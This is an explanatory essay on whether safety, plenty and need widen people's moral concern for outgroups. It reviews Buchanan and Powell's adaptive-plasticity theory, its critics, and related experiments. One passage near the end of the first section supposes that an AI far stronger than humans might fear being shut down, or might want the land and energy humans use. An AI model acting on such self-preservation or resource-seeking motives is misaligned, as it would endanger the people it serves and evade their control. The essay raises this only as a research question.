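# How Abundance, Threat and Need Shape the Moral Inclusion of Outgroups, and Whether the Same Conditions Would Move an AI

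## What does it mean for moral inclusion to expand or contract?

Moral inclusion means treating a being's interests or rights as mattering morally. It expands when a person or society includes more beings or gives some of them more weight, and it contracts when the reverse happens. Many writers picture it as a circle. In the second century the Stoic philosopher Hierocles described the social circles around a person and the duties that go with them, and in 1869 the historian William Lecky wrote that the circle of "benevolent affections" had widened over time. In *Moral circle expansion*, Anthis and Paez (2021) trace the image on to the philosopher Peter Singer, who popularised it in 1981 and credited much of the widening to human reason.

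A rival explanation is that people extend moral concern to outsiders when life is safe and plentiful, and withdraw it when they feel threatened or have to compete. Buchanan and Powell give the fullest version of this view in *The Evolution of Moral Progress*. Testing it requires a precise definition of inclusion, because a group can include outsiders in one sense and exclude them in another. The phrase "safe and plentiful" also combines two conditions that can occur separately, and it omits a third, need.

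### Insiders and outsiders

An outgroup is a set of beings that a group, called the ingroup, regards as outsiders, such as members of another tribe, nation, religion or species. A morality is inclusive if it gives outgroups moral standing of their own and exclusive if it does not. Buchanan and Powell call these moralities "inclusivist" and "exclusivist". In their account, an inclusivist morality must reject limits on moral standing based on race, ethnicity, nationality or species, as well as the idea that outsiders count only when counting them benefits the ingroup.

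The racist culture of the American South was an example of an exclusive morality. Buchanan and Powell recall that when white Southerners met a black person of obvious intelligence, they kept their belief in black inferiority and said that the person must have some white ancestry. The British campaign against the slave trade was an example of an inclusive morality. Parliament outlawed the trade in 1807, when it was still highly profitable, and Anthis and Paez judge that a movement with moral aims did more to end it than economics did. But slavery itself stayed legal in most British colonies until the 1830s, so the law had only begun to give moral weight to enslaved Africans.

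### Who counts, how much, and why

Moral inclusion has two separate dimensions, whom a group counts and how much weight it gives their interests. Crimston, Bain and colleagues (2016), in *Moral expansiveness*, call these the breadth and depth of a person's moral world. For example, a country that lets refugees claim asylum includes them in its moral concern, but it may still give their interests a small fraction of the weight it gives its citizens' interests.

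Inclusion can be strategic, meaning that insiders treat outsiders well because it benefits the insiders, rather than for the outsiders' own sake. Buchanan and Powell describe a theory that bases all of morality on this motive, in which members of a cooperating group grant standing to one another, and only to those who can contribute to the cooperation or disrupt it. They point out that, under this theory, people who can do neither, such as the severely disabled, have no standing even in their own group.

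Breadth, depth and motive can combine in many ways. A ruler who depends on foreign mercenaries may treat them lavishly and drop them when the war ends. Someone else may think that every animal matters a little in its own right and still eat most kinds. A calculating neighbour and a principled one both treat outsiders well while doing so benefits them, and their behaviour differs only once the outsiders can no longer help or harm them. This makes motive hard to infer from archaeological remains. There is good evidence that early human groups traded, intermarried and formed military alliances with distant groups, but archaeologists can't tell from a traded object whether the traders cared about each other.

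Researchers can at least ask living people for their reasons. *When development constricts our moral circle* (Marshall, Wilks and colleagues, 2025) separates moral reasons, such as another person's welfare, from prudential ones, such as one's own safety. *Recognition of intrinsic values of sentient beings* (Lan, Sinhababu and Carrasco) applies the same division to attitudes to nature, which people may value for its own sake or for the benefits it brings them.

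Under Anthis and Paez's definition, a community's moral circle has expanded since an earlier date if beings who then got less than full moral consideration now get more. The definition leaves open whether the change was good, so someone can call it both an expansion and a mistake. It also covers only gross expansion, and a society's circle can expand and contract in the same year. If a society stops counting a group of 1,000 and starts counting two groups of 100 each, its circle has grown by one group but shrunk by 800 individuals.

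Not every change in the moral circle reflects a change in material conditions. Marshall and colleagues review an experiment in which children aged five to ten, in five countries, heard stories about a child who had fallen or was hungry. The youngest mostly thought that any bystander had to help, even a stranger. Older children in the United States and Germany thought only parents had to help, while older children in Uganda held friends and strangers to this duty even more than younger ones did. Marshall and colleagues suspect the cause is cultural learning, which can narrow the circle without any threat or scarcity.

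### Favouring insiders and hating outsiders

A group can leave outsiders worse off without wishing them harm. A manager who hires only the children of friends disadvantages every other applicant but may bear them no ill will. Brewer (1999), in *The Psychology of Prejudice*, argues from cross-cultural research and laboratory experiments that attachment to one's own group is independent of negative attitudes toward other groups, and that much discrimination comes from preferring insiders. Buchanan and Powell add that cultures differ more in how hostile they are to outsiders than in how much they favour their own. They leave open whether hostility and favouritism belong to one psychological system or two.

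Many experiments cannot distinguish loyalty to one's own group from spite toward a rival group. In one of the studies in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict* (2025), 193 supporters of the rival German football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 played a game for money in teams of three. Each player split a sum between a private pool and a shared pool, and money in the shared pool both helped the player's team and hurt the rival team. A generous contribution could therefore come from loyalty, spite or both. Halevy, Weisel and Bornstein used a game that also lets players help their own team without hurting the other. *The influence of perceived threat on the motive attribution asymmetry bias* (2025) reports that their players mostly chose this option and continued to do so after repeated conflict between the groups.

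That result favours Brewer, but *The nasty neighbor effect in humans* (2024) identifies a limit. Most evidence for ingroup favouritism comes from cooperation games, and refusing to help someone is different from paying to take what they have. The difference matters a lot for a theory about threat, because outsiders lose help if danger only makes people cling to their own group, but may be killed if it makes people hostile.

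### How researchers measure inclusion

The best-developed measure is the Moral Expansiveness Scale, which Crimston and colleagues published in 2016. Respondents place each of 30 entities in one of four zones. The list has three entities from each of ten categories: family and friends, the ingroup, outgroups, revered people, stigmatised people, villains, high-sentience animals, low-sentience animals, plants, and the environment.

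| Zone | What placement there means | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Inner circle | Highest concern, with a personal duty to ensure the entity's welfare | 3 |
| Outer circle | Moderate concern and a much weaker duty | 2 |
| Fringes | Minimal concern and no duty | 1 |
| Outside | No concern; feeling any would be "extreme or nonsensical" | 0 |

The points add up to a total between 0 and 90. In the first sample, 117 Americans averaged about 44. Each category could receive up to 9 points. Family and friends averaged 8.9, the ingroup 6.4, outgroups (such as foreigners and people of another religion) 4.5, and plants (such as rose bushes) 2.5. Villains (such as murderers and terrorists) had the lowest average, 1.1.

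Evidence that the total predicts what people do is mixed. Crimston and colleagues invited 89 Australian students to write in support of legal personhood for Tommy, a captive chimpanzee. Each extra point on the scale went with about 6 percent higher odds of writing, though the margin of error included roughly no effect. *Mapping the moral architecture of effective and extraordinary altruism* (2025) compared two groups of unusually altruistic people with ordinary controls. The altruists scored higher, and higher scores went with altruistic attitudes and judgements but with only some altruistic behaviour.

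The same total can describe very different moral circles. A respondent who puts 15 entities in the inner circle and 15 outside scores 45, and so does one who puts 15 in the outer circle and 15 on the fringes, though only the first leaves any out. A high score need not mean warmth to human outsiders either. Law, Syropoulos and colleagues found in *Cross-national insights into moral expansiveness* that at least a quarter of respondents across many countries valued nature over people. Political views can also affect the score. Crimston, Hornsey and colleagues found in *Moral expansiveness short form* (2018) that economic conservatives scored somewhat lower on the full scale, but the link disappeared in a ten-item version without divisive entries such as refugees and national leaders.

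Two other gaps matter more for a theory about threat and plenty. The scale stops at zero, so a respondent who ignores an outgroup and one who wants it destroyed give the same answer. Respondents can also rate one group higher without rating another lower. Law, Bae and colleagues (2026), in *Ideological differences in moral concern reflect circle expansion, not inversion*, had 899 Americans rate various beings on the ordinary scale and then divide 100 points of concern among them. In the ordinary ratings, people who cared more about distant beings cared no less about those close to them. When the points were limited, giving more to strangers and animals left fewer for others, and trade-offs appeared, although respondents of every political leaning still put their own circle first. On the ordinary scale, then, people answer as if concern were abundant. Even the limit on points was hypothetical,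 Dolan (2026) notes in *Viral heatmap gets it wrong*, since no respondent gave up money or time.

General attitude surveys reach far more people but ask cruder questions. The World Values Survey, for example, has long asked which kinds of people respondents would not want as neighbours. Such surveys let researchers compare whole countries over decades. But they measure only the bias people will admit to a stranger, which the textbook chapter *Psychology in Our Social Lives* calls "blatant" bias. A society where prejudice has become embarrassing may therefore look more inclusive than it is. People's opinions can also differ from how they act. Anthis and Paez report that about 87 percent of American adults think farmed animals feel pain and discomfort roughly as humans do, while around 99 percent of the country's farmed animals live on factory farms.

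Law and conduct look like firmer evidence because they require some sacrifice. New Zealand agreed in 2012 to recognise the Whanganui River as a legal person, and the end of the British slave trade cost traders a great deal of money. Still, a statute may go unenforced, or may express the wishes of a determined minority. Conduct can also understate concern. Marshall and colleagues mention people who care about the climate but cannot afford solar panels. Law and conduct reveal motive only in cases where good treatment no longer benefits those who provide it, which is why the abolition of a profitable trade is strong evidence.

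### Abundance, threat and need

Three material conditions might cause moral inclusion to expand or contract. Abundance is how much a group has beyond what it requires. Threat is the danger that outsiders pose, or seem to pose. Need is how much the stronger group depends on the weaker group's labour, trade, soldiers or consent.

Social psychologists distinguish between realistic and symbolic threats. Realistic threats are dangers to a group's safety or resources, such as an army at the border or competition for scarce jobs. Symbolic threats are dangers to its values or traditions, such as the arrival of a new religion. People respond to threat cues, which are signs that outsiders bring violence, disease, competition or the breakdown of shared norms, and they may respond just as strongly when those signs are false.

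Abundance and low threat are separate conditions, though people easily confuse them because poor groups often have to fight over scarce resources. Crimston and colleagues suggest that people's moral concern may narrow when their basic needs go unmet. But abundance can also create threats. The anthropologist Raymond Kelly argues that true war began only with farming, since only a society with a surplus "can afford to have enemies for neighbours". Buchanan and Powell think his argument rests on questionable assumptions, and the archaeological record does not settle it. Even so, a society can have both abundance and high threat, and other combinations are possible too. The ratings below are rough.

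| Group and outsiders | Abundance | Threat | Need |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planters in the American South and the people they enslaved | High | High (fear of revolt) | High |
| A rich modern state and wild great apes | High | Low | Low |
| Early farmers and hostile neighbours, on Kelly's account | High | High | Low |
| Foragers and the groups they traded and married with | Low | Low | High |
| Foragers competing for food in a harsh climate | Low | High | Low |

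Wealth did not calm the planters, and their dependence on the people they held gave them a reason to keep those people alive and captive, but not to respect them. Great apes have almost nothing to bargain with. They posed no threat to Spain, and Spain had little to gain when it took steps in 2008 towards giving them basic rights, so strategic self-interest explains the move poorly.

The planters also acted on two motives, either of which can occur without the other. Their patrols hunted for signs of rebellion. This was a security-driven relation, in which the stronger party acts on the weaker mainly because it fears what the weaker might do. The plantation itself was a resource-driven relation, in which the stronger party acts mainly because it wants what the weaker has, uses or is. If an AI far stronger than humans stood in one of these relations to them, it might fear that they would shut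 it down, or want the land, energy and matter they use. Would abundance, low threat or need hold for such an AI, and if they did, would they lead it to treat humans any better?

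## Why would safety and plenty widen moral concern?

Buchanan and Powell argue that people have an evolved capacity for both inclusive and exclusive morality, and that signs of danger from outsiders bring out the exclusive kind. On this view, safety and plenty widen moral concern mainly by removing what narrows it. They set out an early version of the theory in *Toward a naturalistic theory of moral progress* (2016) and the full version in their 2018 book. They were arguing against people who thought evolution keeps moral concern narrow.

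### The case that evolution made people tribal

Buchanan and Powell use the term "evoconservatives" for opponents, such as the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who hold that humans evolved to care about their own group and that this limits how inclusive any society can become. Sauer (2019), in *Butchering Benevolence Moral Progress beyond the Expanding Circle*, reconstructs their argument. Natural selection favours helpfulness only when it benefits the helper's own genes, as when people feed their children or share food with a neighbour who will return the favour. Helping strangers for nothing brings no such benefit, so the tendency dies out over many generations. Competition between groups strengthens the effect, since a band whose members help one another tends to beat a band whose members do not. On this account, humans evolved to cooperate within their group and to divide everyone they meet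 into "us" and "them".

Evoconservatives may admire universal concern as an ideal, but they conclude that people cannot sustain it and that open borders or full rights for animals would demand too much of them. Some psychological findings fit this view. People feel a good deal for one identifiable victim but noticeably less once there are two, and thinking about everyone they can't help makes them less likely to believe they can help anyone.

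### Concern for beings with nothing to offer

Many people grant moral standing to others who can neither help nor hurt them, so this cannot be the whole explanation. Buchanan and Powell point to bans on blood sports, limits on animal experiments, human-rights law that covers people of every group, and governments' continued spending on people with severe disabilities even under economic strain. They call this wider concern the "inclusivist anomaly".

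Animals are the clearest example. Early human groups relied on them for meat, skin, bone and labour, and a group that spared them would have fallen behind groups that did not. Animal welfare laws still cost money to enforce and hurt the businesses they regulate, while the voters who support them gain nothing themselves.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher suggests a simpler explanation, that moral circles grow when more people become worth cooperating with or dangerous to neglect. He notes that technology has given the poor and oppressed new means of violent retaliation. On his account, a threat can widen the circle, because including a dangerous group may be less damaging than fighting it. Buchanan and Powell reply that animals can neither bargain nor retaliate. They add that neglecting the world's poorest people mostly harms those people, who often cannot make life unpleasant for anyone else.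 Rich countries therefore have little selfish reason to include them.

The anomaly is real, but factory farming shows that it is narrower than a list of laws suggests. Buchanan and Powell also cite figures showing that nearly half of people worldwide help strangers, and they stress that this happened during an economic slump. But those strangers may belong to the helper's own group, and generosity during a slump fits poorly with a theory in which plenty makes people generous.

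### The water flea and the dial

Buchanan and Powell's alternative starts with the water flea. Some species grow spines and a helmet, but only if they detect chemical traces of predators in the water where they develop. Armour protects a flea from predators but slows it down and uses energy, so it is worth growing only where there are predators. Biologists call this adaptive plasticity, an evolved capacity to develop different traits in response to cues from the environment.

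In their hypothesis, exclusive morality is like the fleas' armour, and people develop it when they detect cues that in the past reliably accompanied outsiders who attacked, exploited, competed for resources or carried disease. Unlike fleas, people can also learn about dangerous outsiders from one another. This helps them avoid some fatal encounters, but it also lets false alarms spread.

A group that excludes its neighbours, distrusting and attacking them, loses trade, marriage partners and military allies, and makes destructive fights more likely. Early groups did trade and intermarry, so they had something to lose by being hostile. If every neighbour had always been an enemy, selection could have made hostility permanent. But because some neighbours were good and others bad, a group that could adjust to the neighbours it had did better than one that was always hostile or always friendly.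 It could gain from the good neighbours without falling victim to the bad ones.

Buchanan and Powell first describe the mechanism as a toggle, then acknowledge that a dial may be a better image because inclusion comes in degrees. They compare the dial to the way some plants adjust their growth to the angle of sunlight.

Buchanan and Powell's theory is compatible with more than one version of prehistory. Perhaps the earliest humans lived in tiny families, where anyone a person met was probably kin and it was safe to help everybody. Culture would then have restricted that openness once rival groups began to meet. Or perhaps humans lived in larger, wary groups from the start, and the groups that could override their suspicion benefited. Either history would leave people capable of both openness and suspicion toward outsiders. Buchanan and Powell add that their case against the evoconservatives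 requires only that people have this flexibility, even if selection never favoured it directly.

The way hostility varies with threat explains only part of what Buchanan and Powell set out to explain. A forager who stops fearing the next band and starts trading with it has a selfish reason to treat it well, and they think strategic self-interest governed most such dealings. Some discrimination would also survive in safe surroundings, because favouritism towards insiders varies less than hostility does. Nor does low threat give anyone a reason to care about a severely disabled stranger or a pig.

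### Chimpanzees and bonobos

Chimpanzees and bonobos, humans' closest living relatives, differ much as one would expect if scarcity breeds hostility. Chimpanzees live where food is scarce and scattered, and they often raid neighbouring groups and kill their members. Bonobos have plentiful food that stays in one place, and their groups get along fairly peacefully. Humans are equally closely related to both species, so we cannot tell from ancestry alone which one early humans resembled.

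Buchanan and Powell use anatomical evidence to judge whether the ancestor that humans share with chimpanzees and bonobos was more like one or the other. Domesticated species tend to share juvenile-looking traits, such as smaller teeth, shorter faces, floppy ears and patches of lost pigment, which seem to be a by-product of selection against aggression. The anthropologists Brian Hare, Victoria Wobber and Richard Wrangham argued in 2012 that bonobos went through a similar process without human breeders. If so, bonobos became peaceful after their line split from the chimpanzees', and the shared ancestor was probably more like a chimpanzee. Buchanan and Powell infer that early humans also lived in tight, competing groups. They support this with evidence of organised warfare in stateless societies and of a chaotic climate in the Pleistocene, the epoch that ended about 12,000 years ago.

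The comparison supports their theory less than it seems to. Selection made bonobos gentle over many generations, so they are evidence that plenty can favour peace, but nothing in the comparison suggests that a chimpanzee raised with plentiful food would become gentle too. The comparison also covers only two species, and because plentiful food and peaceful neighbours arrived together for bonobos, we can't tell how much each contributed.

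### Three harsh conditions and three hypotheses

Buchanan and Powell list three conditions that were common where human morality evolved and that generally favoured exclusion:

1. Groups competed severely for resources, and productivity was so low that sharing with outsiders was dangerously expensive.
2. Groups had no institutions, such as markets or security arrangements, that would let them cooperate peacefully with one another.
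3. Outsiders brought a high risk of infection. They could also be "social parasites", meaning newcomers who took without contributing or who did not know or accept the group's norms.

Only the severe competition comes mainly from scarcity. A wealthy group could still face epidemics or have neighbours it could not safely trade with. "Harsh" therefore covers scarcity, high threat and having no way to benefit from outsiders, and relieving one need not relieve the others.

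From the model they draw three hypotheses:

- **Luxury good:** inclusive morality is likely to be widespread and stable only where people have overcome the harsh conditions.
- **Erosion:** inclusive gains can wear away if those conditions return, or if enough people come to believe that they have.
- **False belief:** ordinary mental biases, combined with bad ways of spreading and checking information, can persuade people wrongly that conditions are harsh, especially when powerful people gain from the error.

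Proponents of the luxury-good hypothesis cite the timing of British abolition, which came as productivity was rising, and increases in xenophobia during economic downturns. As evidence of the flexible response behind it, they cite research linking infectious disease to ingroup bias, and experiments in which people from market societies treated strangers more fairly.

In this theory, favourable conditions are necessary for inclusion but not sufficient. Losing safety and plenty should undermine inclusion, but a society that gains them may still never become inclusive. The theory therefore gives firmer predictions about when moral circles shrink than about when they grow.

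Norms can also outlast the conditions that produced them. Buchanan and Powell discuss research that traces the honour culture of the American South to Scotch-Irish herders. Herders tend to live in lawless places where their animals are easy to steal, and a reputation for violence protects them from theft. Southerners kept much of this culture into the twentieth century, long after it had stopped being useful. Buchanan and Powell think it slowed the spread of inclusive norms in the South.

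Exclusion can also sustain itself, because disease, insecurity and poverty make people hostile to outsiders, and the resulting conflict makes all three worse. Inventions can break the cycle. Better farming produces a surplus and makes sharing less of a sacrifice, medicine reduces the danger of infection, and trading institutions give strangers a reason to deal with each other. New moral ideas help as well, but Buchanan and Powell think they change behaviour on a large scale only where people already are, and feel, reasonably secure.

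### What a surplus makes affordable

Buchanan (2020) has since tried to explain how moral concern could extend to beings with nothing to offer. In *Précis*, a summary of his book *Our Moral Fate*, he argues that humans became so good at remaking their surroundings that morality no longer had to serve reproduction. He calls this "surplus reproductive success". A rich society can spare animals and feed helpless strangers and still survive, whereas a band near starvation that did so might have died out.

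On this account, low threat removes a reason to harm outsiders and a surplus removes the penalty for helping them, but neither supplies a motive. Buchanan attributes the motive to mass literacy, a culture in which people expect reasons from one another, and "moral pioneers" who lead a change without having to be saints. In the earlier book, he and Powell gave a similar role to what they call open-ended normativity, people's ability to spell out, criticise and revise the rules they live by.

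Someone who believes that human suffering is wrong can reason their way to the view that animal suffering is wrong too. But Buchanan notes that people who reason consistently from a mistaken view of which characteristics matter will end up approving of exclusion. So the part of the theory that explains why people care about others for their own sake depends on people having the right arguments and being willing to hear them. Safety and plenty give people a chance to consider those arguments but don't supply them.

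### Why false alarms cost less than misplaced trust

People often fear outsiders who mean them no harm. Buchanan and Powell trace this to early human life, when trusting a dangerous stranger could get someone killed, while fearing a harmless one only meant missing a chance to cooperate. Selection under those conditions would favour people who erred towards fear.

Some simple arithmetic brings out how strong this tilt can be. Let p be the chance that a stranger is hostile, L the loss from trusting a hostile stranger, and G the gain from cooperating with a friendly one. Avoiding the stranger brings neither gain nor loss. Trust then yields (1 − p)G − pL on average, and this falls below zero when

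p > G / (G + L).

With L = 100 and G = 5, the threshold is 5/105, or about 5 percent. Suppose that 10 in every 100 strangers are hostile. Trusting all of them gains 90 × 5 = 450 and loses 10 × 100 = 1,000, so avoiding all of them is better, even though 90 are not hostile. If only 3 in 100 are hostile, trusting all of them gains 97 × 5 = 485 and loses 3 × 100 = 300, so trust is better. A change of a few percentage points in the danger, real or imagined, can change which policy is better.

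Other made-up numbers show how different conditions move the threshold.

| Situation | Loss from misplaced trust (L) | Gain from cooperation (G) | Avoid strangers when the chance of hostility exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 100 | 5 | 5% |
| The group needs what strangers offer | 100 | 50 | 33% |
| Courts and police limit the damage | 20 | 5 | 20% |
| Both | 20 | 50 | 71% |
| Wealth halves both stakes | 50 | 2.5 | 5% |

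Threat affects p and L, while need affects G. Abundance can make trust more or less sensible, because a rich group can absorb a theft that would have starved a poor one, but it also has less use for what the stranger offers. If wealth reduces L and G in the same proportion, the threshold does not move. Plenty makes trust more sensible only when it reduces the harm from a mistake by a larger proportion than it reduces the value of a partner.

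Buchanan and Powell count only the lost opportunity when they discuss mistaken fear, but they include the fights that hostility provokes when they discuss the harms of exclusion. If a friendly stranger who is treated as an enemy hits back, and this adds 20 to the loss, the threshold in the starting case rises from 5 percent to 20 percent. The case for erring on the side of fear is therefore much stronger when fear leads to quiet avoidance than when it leads to open aggression.

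The formula covers only strategic inclusion, since a group that follows it trusts strangers because trust pays.

### How leaders make threats

Two habits of mind make false alarms more likely. The anthropologist Lawrence Hirschfeld found that young children sort people into groups and assume that a group's members share a hidden essence that governs how they behave. The philosopher Sarah-Jane Leslie describes how people who see or hear of one member of an outgroup doing something violent then come to expect violence from all its members, but don't generalise from admirable acts in the same way. Buchanan and Powell think this difference suggests that the habit is a way of managing danger. If people were simply treating human groups as they treat animal species, they would generalise from good behaviour as readily as from bad.

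Leaders who benefit from exclusion can exploit these habits. Some create harsh conditions by starting wars that wreck public health and leave people fighting over what remains. Others only persuade people that such conditions exist. In the 1950s and 1960s, white Southerners who opposed school integration blamed "outside agitators", implying that their communities were content and that outsiders were invading them.

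Genocidal propaganda first teaches people to recognise a group as different, then presents its members as less than human and as carriers of disease. Schools in Nazi Germany taught children to identify Jews by the supposed shape of their noses, and Nazi speeches and cartoons portrayed Jews as plague-carrying rats. Propagandists in Rwanda called Tutsis cockroaches. Comparing people to vermin stirs up disgust and weakens the inhibition against killing human beings. Buchanan and Powell argue that nobody would need to portray victims this way if audiences didn't already think that human beings deserved moral consideration. A German teachers' manual told teachers to instil the Golden Rule, but to make clear that it applied only to racial comrades.

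The same methods work against insiders. Supporters of eugenics, the movement to control who had children, claimed that people with "defective" heredity were multiplying fast enough to endanger civilisation. They compared these people to sewage in the water supply and calculated how much wealth their descendants would consume. Such propaganda raises the apparent loss, L, in the threshold. If L rises from 100 to 1,000 while G stays at 5, even a 1 percent chance of harm is enough to justify exclusion.

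False beliefs about threats can also come true when people act on them. Leaders in fascist Italy, Nazi Germany and militarist Japan believed that nations had to dominate or perish, and that each nation had to control all the resources its economy required. Anyone who accepted both beliefs had a reason to attack before rivals grew stronger. By acting on these beliefs, the leaders destroyed the institutions that had made peaceful dealings possible, and left their opponents in a world nearly as dangerous as the one the leaders had imagined. The democracies then dehumanised their enemies too, and bombed civilians in German and Japanese cities.

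In his later book, Buchanan also describes how tribal hostility comes to divide members of the same society. He argues that ideologies spread because they help groups compete for power within that society. They unite supporters and portray opponents as unable to reason, which makes bargaining with them seem pointless. He fears that such tribal moralities may be destroying democracy.

Sauer notes that if believing conditions are harsh is enough to trigger exclusion, the conditions themselves may have little effect. People who lived in real hardship without noticing it might stay inclusive. That seems right about attitudes, but less so about how long they last. A group that gives away food it needs will go hungry whatever it believes, so material conditions still limit how long it can stay generous.

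The emphasis on belief also makes the theory hard to refute. If a rich and peaceful society turns against a minority, a defender can say that its people felt threatened. If it never becomes inclusive, the defender can say that some other necessary condition was missing. Buchanan and Powell reply that philosophers no longer treat falsifiability as the gold standard and that their model brings scattered findings under one explanation. That is a fair defence of a framework, but researchers still have to measure how threatened people feel before looking at whom they exclude.

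The luxury-good hypothesis is easier to test, since one poor and insecure society with widespread, lasting concern for outsiders would count against it. The long history of vegetarianism among Jains, Hindus and Buddhists is a possible example. Buchanan and Powell answer that believers may have avoided meat to escape the cycle of reincarnation rather than for the animals' sake. They may be right about some believers, but they offer no evidence about most believers' motives.

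### Does the theory fail where people need it most?

Sauer argues that Buchanan and Powell concede too much to the evoconservatives. If inclusive attitudes spread only in prosperous and peaceful places, then the evoconservatives are right about poor and violent places, where minorities most need moral inclusion. A society would also need peace and cooperation before it could become inclusive, even though inclusion is meant to produce them.

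Buchanan and Powell's book offers material for an answer to Sauer's objection. A vaccine, a better crop or a working police force can make life less harsh without anyone first becoming more inclusive, and they recommend this kind of improvement. More inclusive attitudes can then follow. This answer works over decades but offers little to a minority in the middle of a civil war, so Sauer's objection still holds in that case.

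Sauer's own remedy is to rely less on sympathy. Millions of people cooperate to make a simple pen, and hardly any of them care about the person who will write with it. Markets bring about this cooperation by making it profitable to serve strangers. Elections similarly lead politicians who want power to give some weight to what the majority wants. Sauer compares these institutions to science, which let humans reach the moon with brains that had barely changed in 10,000 years. He accepts that institutions can later make people more trusting and fair, but he doesn't think the institutions depend on those traits.

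Institutions of this kind may protect people whom sympathy would never reach. But markets give people a reason to treat buyers and sellers well, and elections give politicians a reason to attend to voters. Farmed animals, infants and people with very severe disabilities cannot buy, sell or vote. Sauer's institutions extend strategic inclusion to enormous numbers of people, but that inclusion still depends on being needed by others. For beings whom nobody needs, there is no obvious substitute for Buchanan and Powell's kind of concern.

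Sauer also suggests working on emotions that are easier to change than sympathy. Shame once sustained duelling in Europe and foot-binding in China, and after centuries both customs collapsed within a generation or so. He argues that disgust at gay people and interracial couples has also weakened, mostly for reasons other than growing sympathy. He therefore thinks that disgust, unlike sympathy, is not a luxury good. But propagandists also exploit how easily these emotions change. Buchanan and Powell also treat disgust as one of the responses that threat cues trigger. If they are right, disgust would be harder to redirect in hard times.

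### Is wider concern always an improvement?

The philosopher Kim Sterelny raises a different problem in *Evolutionary Foundations for a Theory of Moral Progress?*. He agrees that human moral thinking is flexible but explains its evolution differently. He argues that Buchanan and Powell beg the question against relational views of obligation, which hold that what people owe one another comes from relations between them, such as membership of the same cooperating community, rather than from features everyone shares. Someone with such a view can accept that safety makes people more inclusive but deny that it makes them morally better. Sterelny adds that the theory is less naturalistic than it appears, because Buchanan and Powell never identify the natural facts that would make their inclusive principles true.

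In *Reply to Comments*, Buchanan and Powell (2019) accept some of their critics' points but maintain that none undermines the core thesis. They are right about the causal part of the theory, because whether safety and plenty widen moral concern is an empirical question, and a relational theorist and a believer in universal rights could agree on the answer. Sterelny's objection counts more against calling the change "progress" than against the causal claim. Buchanan and Powell concede in their book that greater inclusiveness is not always better and that it must leave room for special ties.

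Michael Brownstein and Daniel Kelly, who reviewed the book, worry about those ties. They cite a study of more than 1.5 million people in 166 countries, which found that strong social relationships were nearly necessary for being very happy. The large states and global markets that helped inclusive values spread may also have weakened the small communities where such relationships form. Brownstein and Kelly do not think inclusive values and close communities must conflict, but they do think Buchanan and Powell left a large part of a good life out of their account. They add that, if the theory is correct, climate change could be a disaster for moral inclusion, because it would make life harsher for many people and make it seem even harsher to others.

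### How much rests on the story about early humans?

Clarke (2019), in *The Space Between*, doubts Buchanan and Powell's evolutionary history. Bones, footprints and broken pots reveal little about what early humans wanted or feared, so scientists fill the gap with stories shaped by their own assumptions. She finds three such biases in Buchanan and Powell's account: a preference for innate causes, a focus on men, and a liberal preference for individual independence.

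Clarke notes that ethnocentrism appears at around the age of three, by which time a child has had plenty of time to learn that help usually comes from people who look like family. Buchanan and Powell themselves admit that nobody has proved the bias innate. Their focus on men comes from the standard account they adopt, in which morality grew out of warfare and big-game hunting. Clarke offers a rival account in which it grew out of childcare. Human infants are unusually helpless, and hunter-gatherer mothers give birth every two or three years, almost twice as often as chimpanzees do. A mother with several dependent children needed help from grandmothers, siblings and unrelated members of the group, and everyone involved had to learn patience, empathy and whom to trust. On this account, people already cared about others outside their family before anyone extended that care to strangers.

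Clarke's third charge is about the kind of society moral progress aims for. If more cooperation were always better, the best society would resemble a body whose cells have given up their independence, and Buchanan and Powell clearly don't want that. They think morality involves more than cooperation or inclusion. Clarke replies that they should then say openly how much of their ideal comes from liberal politics.

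Clarke says that the rival story may make "only a little" difference to the theory, because mothers too can be ruthless towards anyone who threatens their children, and people probably give care more freely when they feel safe and well supplied. Her version would put more weight on good parenting. In their reply, Buchanan and Powell list the neglect of women among the criticisms they answer. Their main claim can survive this criticism because it requires only that people respond flexibly to threat. A related criticism is that they treat the ancestral environment as a single thing. Lewens (2019), in *The Progress of Moral Evolution*, finds tensions in their use of that idea, and a year later Buchanan wrote that the pressures towards tribalism had varied between places and periods. That revision helps the theory, because a flexible response is most useful where conditions vary.

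Clarke also doubts the water flea comparison, because the flea's armour depends on a short period of development and then stays for life, whereas several of Buchanan and Powell's own examples involve adults who turned against their neighbours within a few years. She thinks a better model would be a "facultative" response, which people can switch on and off throughout their lives. The two models call for different evidence. If childhood conditions fix how widely people extend moral concern, an economic depression should affect those who grew up in it, perhaps decades later. But if the response stays flexible in adults, a frightening piece of news might change whom they care about within hours.

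## Do people exclude outsiders more when times are hard?

Poor places differ from rich ones in their laws, schools and religions as well as their incomes, so a gap in tolerance between them doesn't show that hardship caused it. Shocks such as cold summers and plagues of insects are better evidence, because people don't choose them and researchers can compare the same town before and after. Researchers have used this approach to study medieval pogroms, lynching in the American South, and the effects of the Black Death and dozens of wars. Some shocks made people treat outsiders worse, and others made little difference. In two cases, violence against outsiders fell most where the shock hit hardest.

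### Rivalry and scarcity in experiments

According to realistic conflict theory, groups turn hostile when they compete for something only one of them can have. In the theory's best-known test, in 1954, the psychologist Muzafer Sherif and his colleagues took 22 boys aged about eleven to a summer camp at Robbers Cave in Oklahoma. The researchers split the boys into two groups, let each settle in, and then had them compete in a tournament with prizes only for the winners. The groups traded insults, burned flags and raided each other's cabins. Relations improved once the staff arranged problems that the groups had to solve together, such as a failed water supply.

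The campers were neither poor nor hungry, so the study suggests that rivalry can produce hostility without hardship. But it compared only two groups, and the adults who ran the camp wanted a conflict to study. Competition evidently doesn't always produce hostility. At an earlier camp, in 1953, Sherif's team tried to set two groups of boys against each other, but the boys stayed friendly and the team abandoned the study.

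Buchanan and Powell claim that signs of danger from outsiders set off fear, anger and disgust, citing Sherif's work and a 2006 meta-analysis by Riek, Mania and Gaertner. The meta-analysis pooled studies and found that people who feel more threatened by a group tend to think worse of it. But people who already dislike a group are also quicker to call it a threat, so the correlation doesn't show which comes first.

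Experimenters can control whether people are thinking about scarcity. In 2014 the psychologists Amy Krosch and David Amodio reported that people reminded of economic scarcity had a lower threshold for seeing a mixed-race face as Black. Scarcity also led people to picture Black faces as darker, and other participants who saw the resulting images gave less money to the people shown. These effects appeared even though nobody in the experiments faced a rival or an enemy. But a reminder of scarcity in a laboratory is very different from a failed harvest, so people may respond differently to real hardship.

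### Cold summers and the persecution of Jews

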